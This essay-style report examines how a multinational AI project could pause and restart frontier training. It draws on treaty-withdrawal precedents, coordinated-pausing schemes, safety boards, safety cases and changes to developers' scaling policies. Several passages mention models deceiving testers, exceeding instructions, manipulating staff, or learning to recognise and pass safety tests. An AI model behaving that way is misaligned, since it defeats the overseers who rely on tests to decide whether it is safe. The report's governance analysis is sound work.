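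The United States had no such difficulty with ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that it was designing with Europe, Japan and Russia. Congress refused further money in 1998, and the Americans left when the design agreement ran out. The others redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much. In January 2003 George W. Bush announced that the United States would return, and in 2006 it signed the construction agreement with six partners. Under that agreement, members other than the host, Europe, could withdraw only after ten years and would still owe their share of the construction costs. Congress nevertheless cut the American payment for 2008 from a planned $160 million to about $11 million. A parliament that objected to a pause could likewise cut its country's payments to an AI project without giving notice of withdrawal.

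Austria's attempt to leave CERN lasted 11 days. On 7 May 2009 Johannes Hahn, the science minister, announced that the country would leave at the end of 2010, to save about €20 million a year for other research. Physicists protested, thousands of people signed a petition, and on 18 May Chancellor Werner Faymann overruled him. CERN's rules helped Hahn's opponents a little. A withdrawal takes effect only at the end of the year after the notice, so they had time to change the government's mind before Austria lost anything.

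Germany and France could not save their joint fighter aircraft. President Macron and Chancellor Merkel launched the programme, whose estimated cost reached €100 billion, in 2017. Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* (2026) dates the handshake between the manufacturers, Airbus and Dassault, to 2018. Večernji list's *Skupi projekt osuđen na propast* traces the final quarrel to the summer of 2025, when Dassault insisted on leading the aircraft's design and treating Airbus as a subcontractor. Airbus refused, and Germany began considering working with Sweden or joining the fighter programme of Britain, Italy and Japan.

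A last attempt at compromise failed in March 2026, according to Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie*. 24.hu's *Megbukott a közös német-francia harci repülőgépek projektje* (2026) reports that Germany had long wanted to stop, while Macron insisted on continuing. On 5 June Chancellor Merz told Macron privately that the joint fighter jet project was over, and the news became public three days later. The two countries still planned to develop the software that links aircraft and drones.

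Világgazdaság's *Merznek nem tetszett, hogy csak kispados, sértődés lett a vége* (2026) adds that Paris had hinted it might reconsider a joint tank programme if the fighter failed. The hint did not keep Germany in the fighter programme. Germany had other possible partners, and the governments had committed money one stage at a time, so no treaty like Concorde's prevented it from leaving. The dispute was also mainly between companies, which refused to work together even after two leaders tried to persuade them. In an AI project with several contractors, a company that disliked a pause might similarly press its own government to leave.

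Britain and Austria wanted to leave to save money, the United States lost interest over the reactor's cost and purpose, and Germany wanted a bigger share of the work. None of them wanted to leave because of a safety pause. These cases show how outside options and penalties affect the decision to leave, but they are little evidence of how governments would behave if they thought the project might kill them.

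### How often governments go through with it

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals from 1914 to 2022, or three to four a year across more than 500 organisations. They report that governments carry out about 10% of their threats to leave, and that about half of the countries that withdraw later return.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Some threats are bluffs, but governments drop others because they got what they wanted. In 2018 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs and then stayed. When it threatened to leave NATO the same year, allies sped up their increases in defence spending. A threat that succeeded in ending a pause would count among the 90%.

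Whaling is the closest precedent for a joint halt to a profitable activity. In 1959 several countries threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission over its quotas. The commission changed its policies, and Britain and Japan stayed, but the Netherlands left and returned in 1962. In 1982 the commission agreed to suspend all commercial whaling. Canada left that year, Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later, and Japan announced its departure in 2018 after years of failed negotiations.

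The suspension is still in force. By 1982 most of the commission's members no longer hunted whales, so they had little to lose when the whalers left. That is the second condition in the model, and an AI project would rarely meet it, because a country that goes back to training a dangerous model could harm everyone who stayed in the pause.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that countries are more likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of the other members. They are also more likely to leave when their power is declining, because they expect to have less bargaining power later. Both could happen during a long pause. A government elected on a promise of growth would disagree with more cautious partners. A country whose advantage lay in its stock of chips would see that advantage shrink as the chips aged, so it would do better to threaten to leave early.

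One departure seldom leads to others, unless the country that leaves is powerful. When Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight countries followed within five years. The loss of founding members also makes an organisation more likely to collapse. The United States is both a founder of the reference project and by far its most powerful member, so its exit would be the most likely to lead to other departures and to the project's collapse.

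Leaving hurts a country even without formal penalties. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue that investors and other governments trust a country less after it backs out of a commitment. This loss of trust would matter more to New Zealand than to a country that expected to have the world's only superintelligence.

American behaviour in 2026 suggests that voting power strongly affects whether the United States stays in an international body. In January it announced that it would leave 66 such bodies, but only a handful were formal organisations to which it belonged as a member state. It stayed in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes. The Trump administration would therefore have less reason to leave a project in which it held 52% of the votes. But the rules that best allow the allies to force a pause are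 also the most likely to make Washington leave.

### Exit terms that would protect a pause

The notice period should last longer than the pauses the members expect to need. Under Intelsat's agreement, a withdrawal took effect after three months, so a member that gave notice on the first day of a six-month pause could have left halfway through it. CERN's rule gives between 12 and 24 months, which would cover a pause of about a year and would often outlast the anger that prompted the notice. The ban on outside training would have to remain binding throughout the notice period, and preferably for some years afterwards.

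Intelsat had two other useful rules. A member lost its votes as soon as it gave notice to leave, and it still had to pay its share of existing commitments. If the reference project copied the first rule, the United States would lose its 52% of the votes when it gave notice. It could then no longer vote to restart, and the remaining members could vote to keep the pause.

Penalties should depend on why a member leaves. In the two-member example, a charge of 15 only on a member that left and then trained frontier models would make A's threat empty but leave B's credible. A country that left because it thought the project was reckless could do so without penalty if it trained no frontier models itself. Other members could check this fairly easily for a large country, because training runs above the treaty's limit need enormous data centres. A government might hide smaller runs, which would become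 more dangerous as algorithms improve.

The project should also limit what a departing member can take. The draft treaty already gives the project ownership of its models, and members could add that it owns the chips wherever they are. Locking the weights at the start of a pause would keep the newest model from a member that left. Staff would be harder to keep, since no democracy could easily stop its citizens from going home and working for their own government.

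Regular reviews would give unhappy members an alternative to leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend scheduled discussions of members' grievances instead of concessions to whoever complains. In a paused project, the natural time for these discussions would be when members check the restart condition.

None of these terms would stop an American government that was determined to leave. No court could make it pay, and it could quickly seize the data centres on its territory. The allies' best protection would be holding half of the computing power, most of the parts of the encrypted model and much of the equipment for making new chips. If the United States left, it would have to rebuild its newest model or break the encryption with half of the chips it had used before. That might take long enough for a pause of a few months to serve its purpose, and American negotiators would probably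 notice this before they signed.

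## Rules for stopping and restarting set in advance

Governments are most likely to accept long notice periods, locked weights and rules about pausing when they join, before any of them has a reason to leave. By the time a warning sign appears, ministers may have promised growth, managers may have announced a launch date, and contractors may depend on the next training run. When the founders write the treaty, they face none of these pressures, and no government knows whether it will later be the impatient member or the cautious one.

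Agreeing early also gets around ordinary impatience. Suppose a pause would cost members $10 billion immediately and prevent $15 billion of expected harm a year later, and that they count anything in the future at half its value. When the time to pause comes, they weigh a $10 billion cost against a $7.5 billion benefit and carry on. A year earlier, both lie in the future, so they weigh $5 billion against $7.5 billion and favour the pause. If they bind themselves then, the pause happens. Economists call this precommitment, and it works only if the members can't easily undo the agreement when the pause is due.

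### Five steps for a pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the best-known template for such rules, a five-step scheme for competing developers.

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already on sale, and stops publishing related research.
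3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls.
5. Developers restart only when they have met a safety threshold.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or law. With a shared auditor, developers would need the auditor's permission to restart. Alaga and Schuett think this option comes close to the best mix of useful and achievable, though they eventually want legal requirements.

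A consolidated project could write most of this into its treaty. The third step would still matter if the project hired several contractors, because one contractor's model might share a dangerous ability that tests had found in another's. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold competitors back, or that a lagging one might do so to catch up. Contractors competing for the next training run would have the same temptation.

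Alaga and Schuett do not say how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause. They cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that AGI labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but agreement was high partly because nobody had defined "sufficiently".

### Stopping by default

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes seven safety features for a project run by the US government alone, including pause protocols, a board with binding authority, internal auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage. The project would still have foreign adversaries, but she argues that centralising development would let it set a single list of thresholds without fearing that a less careful company would overtake it.

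Under her protocols, even a junior engineer could halt a training run if they suspected extreme and imminent danger. The engineer would contact one designated person, who would carry out the halt. That person would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the engineer would have to justify the halt in a written report. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, up to the board. Toyota has long let any production worker stop the line in a similar way.

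This addresses the pressure on staff to keep quiet, which engineers at Thiokol faced the night before the Challenger launch. Managers could get around it by punishing people who stop runs without good cause, until nobody dares to stop one. Hastings-Woodhouse also mentions the risk of sabotage disguised as concern for safety. If the project considered sabotage the greater risk, it could instead let junior staff request a pause, which auditors would have to consider quickly, but they might still be too slow for a fast-moving danger.

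OpenAI adopted a narrower default in the summer of 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The weak point is the person making that judgement, because if only one alert in 200 is real, someone who dismisses them all will be right 99.5% of the time and will look efficient.

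A broader default would let permission to train expire unless renewed, much as Japan's reactors went offline after Fukushima when their regular inspections came due. An AI project could issue three-month permits, so that training would stop if the board could not agree to renew them. Stopping would then not require a majority, which is hard to assemble when the evidence is unclear.

Thresholds are easier to evade. A developer can train a model to pass the tests, or change the rule shortly before it applies. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next tier of models eight days before it began applying it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that the safeguards no longer had to prevent theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. The founders could limit such late changes by agreeing that any weakening of a threshold applies only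 to models whose training starts a year or more after the vote.

### Making developers prove that a model is safe

When evidence is unclear, the side without the burden of proof has the advantage. Requiring a safety case is one way to put that burden on people who want to continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Nuclear regulators already work this way. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that American reactor designers must show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

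In her project, technical teams would present a safety case to the board before pretraining, after pretraining, before staff used the model internally, and before the model gained access to any new system. The board would need a supermajority to let them proceed. She concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's, and accepts that a project that kept to the rule would probably have to pause. She would also pause if it became clear that reliable tests could not be ready in time.

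OpenAI moved some way in this direction on 28 September 2026, three days after announcing its broadest pause. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour too complex to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a reactor.

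According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the September guidelines would be enough but thought they would put the industry far ahead of where it was if fully implemented.

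A safety case can also become paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the contractors and officials responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as an exercise in documenting that belief. An AI project would need someone outside the team that wanted to train the next model, with the time, access and incentive to look for flaws in each safety case.

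### A board that can say no

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Management can reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. But Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts whose refusal would bind the project. The board would decide only whether training or using a model was safe, and would leave strategy and diplomacy to the government.

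Such a board addresses the pressure from deadlines, provided its members don't owe their careers to the project. The usual ways around it are to control what the board sees or who sits on it. One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on safety at American nuclear weapons sites. In 2018 a Department of Energy order restricted the board's access to information and staff, and Congress had to strengthen the board's legal rights the following year. Hastings-Woodhouse also borrows the structure of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. President Trump dismissed one of its five members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

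A joint project could protect its safety board better than a national project could, because several governments could each appoint members and no single president could dismiss them all. But the United States, which would pay for most of the project, might insist on choosing the chair or on keeping sensitive test results from foreign members.

### Money and chips

A pause is harder to begin if it threatens salaries and contracts. When Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. A joint project could do the same by having members pay into a reserve before the first large training run. On the earlier estimates, a year's pause would require from about $0.7 billion to nearly $5 billion per gigawatt, depending mainly on how much other work the chips did in the meantime.

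The reserve would address contractors' and managers' fear of losing their funding. But legislators could divert the money, so members would have to pay in advance into an account that no single member controlled. A generous reserve could also remove the incentive to finish the safety work. Alaga and Schuett cite simpler advice for project managers, which is to plan other work for the chips in advance and not to promise release dates.

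Members could also release computing power in stages, each after a safety review. The project would then commit less money before each decision, so past spending would create less pressure to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the board's approval for every run at a new level of compute. The number of approvals would depend on the size of the steps. When she wrote, OpenAI was committed to testing its models every time effective compute doubled, Anthropic every time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind every time it rose sixfold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. A hundredfold increase would lead to six, three and two rounds of tests respectively.

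A project could get around the limits by underestimating how much its algorithms had improved, or by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. It could also build the next data centre while the review was still under way, then use the idle chips as an argument for continuing. Banning early building would delay the project by a year or more even if the model turned out to be safe, because a large data centre takes that long to build. A better rule might let the project build early but require it to have contracts to rent out the chips if the board refused permission.

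### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test so far of whether a developer will keep a promise to pause. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, as it recounts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic published the first that September. In it, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

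From the start, the promise had an exception for an emergency in which a rogue state was recklessly building dangerous AI. By 2025 the exception was wider, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic could lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. OpenAI reserves a similar right.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, Anthropic promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

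Anthropic mainly argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that the company stopping on its own would not have helped anyone. Anthropic also said that its models had come close to the thresholds without clearly crossing them, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements without outside help.

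Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that the change suggested Anthropic was moving into triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and the promise was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it put the company at a disadvantage.

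Even without the pledge, Anthropic stopped some of its work several times later that year. This suggests that a developer can pause for a few weeks without a binding promise. It is weak evidence that one would pause for a year, which the original policy could have required.

A project without rivals would not have Anthropic's main reason for breaking the promise. Under version 3.0, a developer should be willing to delay if it has a large lead, and a project without rivals would have the largest lead possible. Governments could also help it with security. But test results would still be ambiguous, and governments can't supply a proof of safety because researchers don't know how to write one.

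A project without rivals might also find new reasons to loosen its rules. Its leaders could cite the deaths that earlier cures might prevent, or a secret laboratory abroad that nobody could rule out, as Groves did with Germany. They might also face less embarrassment, because a classified government project could amend its rules without telling the public. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, journalists, competitors and its own staff could all compare the old policy with the new one. Requiring the project to publish every change to its thresholds would be a simple protection, since thresholds can be public even when test results are secret.

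### Pauses that never end

A pause committed to in advance can last too long. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban, or that governments might keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He compares one way this could happen to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrived, officials would face the risk immediately while the benefits lay in the future, so they would choose a later date. The same impatience that makes a project put off pausing would then make officials put off the launch.

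It could also happen if officials were perfectly consistent. Bostrom suggests that the people who control the launch may always be fairly young and healthy, with good reason to wait a few decades. By then, a new group of fairly young and healthy people will be in charge.

Competition normally prevents endless delay, because a leader's pause ends when somebody catches up. Bostrom therefore thinks endless delay is a greater worry if the technology is controlled by a single dominant actor or by an international body with broad discretion over timing. A joint project would be both. If the treaty also banned frontier training everywhere else, nobody could restart the work without the members' consent.

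Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, arguing that nobody knows how hard it is to align a superintelligence. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they would prepare for a long halt and let world leaders shorten it if the problem turned out to be easier. They add that governments would need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, and that a government can end an unnecessary pause but nobody can reverse extinction. This last argument is less persuasive to an 80-year-old, who may die during a ten-year pause.

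They want the halt to be temporary, and suggest ending it when alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve, experts agree that the methods will work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation are in place, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. Leaders could add other conditions, such as progress on unemployment.

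A long list of conditions makes restarting much less likely. If each of those four conditions had an 80% chance of being met within ten years, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all four would be 41%. With three more such conditions, it would fall to 21%. Expert agreement may be the hardest condition to meet, since experts now disagree about almost all the relevant questions.

The suspension of commercial whaling shows how a halt can outlast its stated purpose. When members of the whaling commission agreed to it in 1982, they promised to review it by 1990. In 1994 they accepted a formula scientists had devised for setting cautious quotas, but they have never used it because by then many members opposed whaling on principle. A pause in AI could also outlast its purpose if people came to see superintelligence as wrong in itself. AI would have far more customers and investors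 pressing for a restart than whaling did, so a joint project is probably more likely to stop too briefly than for too long. That could change once the restriction is worldwide and the industry has shrunk.

### Expiry dates and restart conditions

An expiry date makes a pause easier to begin, because people who doubt the danger know how long it can last. In 1994 American supporters of a ban on many semi-automatic weapons accepted a ten-year limit to help it through Congress, and the House passed it by only two votes. The limit helped the ban pass, but it also meant that Congress had to vote again to renew it. The ban lapsed in 2004, although polls found that most Americans wanted to keep it.

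However, an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a ban will end. In late 2015 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create babies with edited genes. The ban is part of an annual spending bill, so it expires every year, but Congress has kept renewing it.

Bostrom's basic model gives a rough idea of how much an expiry date on a pause reduces safety. Suppose the starting risk is 20% and safety work halves it every year. If the pause expires after a year and the launch follows immediately, the risk at launch is 10%, and the pause gains about 73% as many expected years of life as the 2.6-year pause the planner would choose. If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes only a tenth of it each year, the risk at launch after a one-year pause is 45%, and the pause gains only about a quarter as much as the 9.4-year pause the planner would choose. Expiry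 dates are therefore most dangerous when the safety problem is hard, which is also when officials are most likely to misjudge how long they need.

A restart condition based on evidence avoids this, and Alaga and Schuett suggest making it stricter than the condition that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. Stricter conditions also hold back systems that are safe enough. The table assumes that the project restarts only after a set number of consecutive passes, and that each system has a fixed probability of failing each test.

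| Passes required | A system that fails 5% of tests gets through | A system that fails 20% of tests gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% |
| 20 | 36% | 1% |

Requiring 20 passes almost eliminates mistaken restarts, but it also holds back the safer system nearly two times out of three, and the project would then have to improve the system and try again. A model that learned to recognise the tests would pass any number of them.

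The members could combine a date with a restart condition by agreeing that the date forces a decision but does not itself restart the work. A first pause might last three months, after which the project would publish its progress against the restart condition and the safety board would vote. The default if the board could not agree would then matter a great deal. If the founders were evenly and independently divided, a pause would have a 0.1% chance of surviving four reviews in a row if each extension were a major decision, and a 45% chance if restarting were.

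That choice affects how willing members are to begin. A government that expects to be impatient would readily accept the first rule but might refuse the second. The founders could start with the first rule and move to the second once clear evidence of danger emerged during a pause, though impatient members would then have reason to dispute what counted as clear.

Restarting can also be dangerous. If the project keeps improving its algorithms and buying chips during a pause, it can use both advances at once when the pause ends. Alaga and Schuett warn of a sudden jump in capabilities, and suggest limiting how much more capable safety work may make the models during the pause. The project could also restart in steps. In August 2026 OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into its hardened environments first, while many other Astra workloads waited. A project without rivals could go further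 and begin with a training run no larger than its last one, though members who had waited a year for better models would have to wait again.
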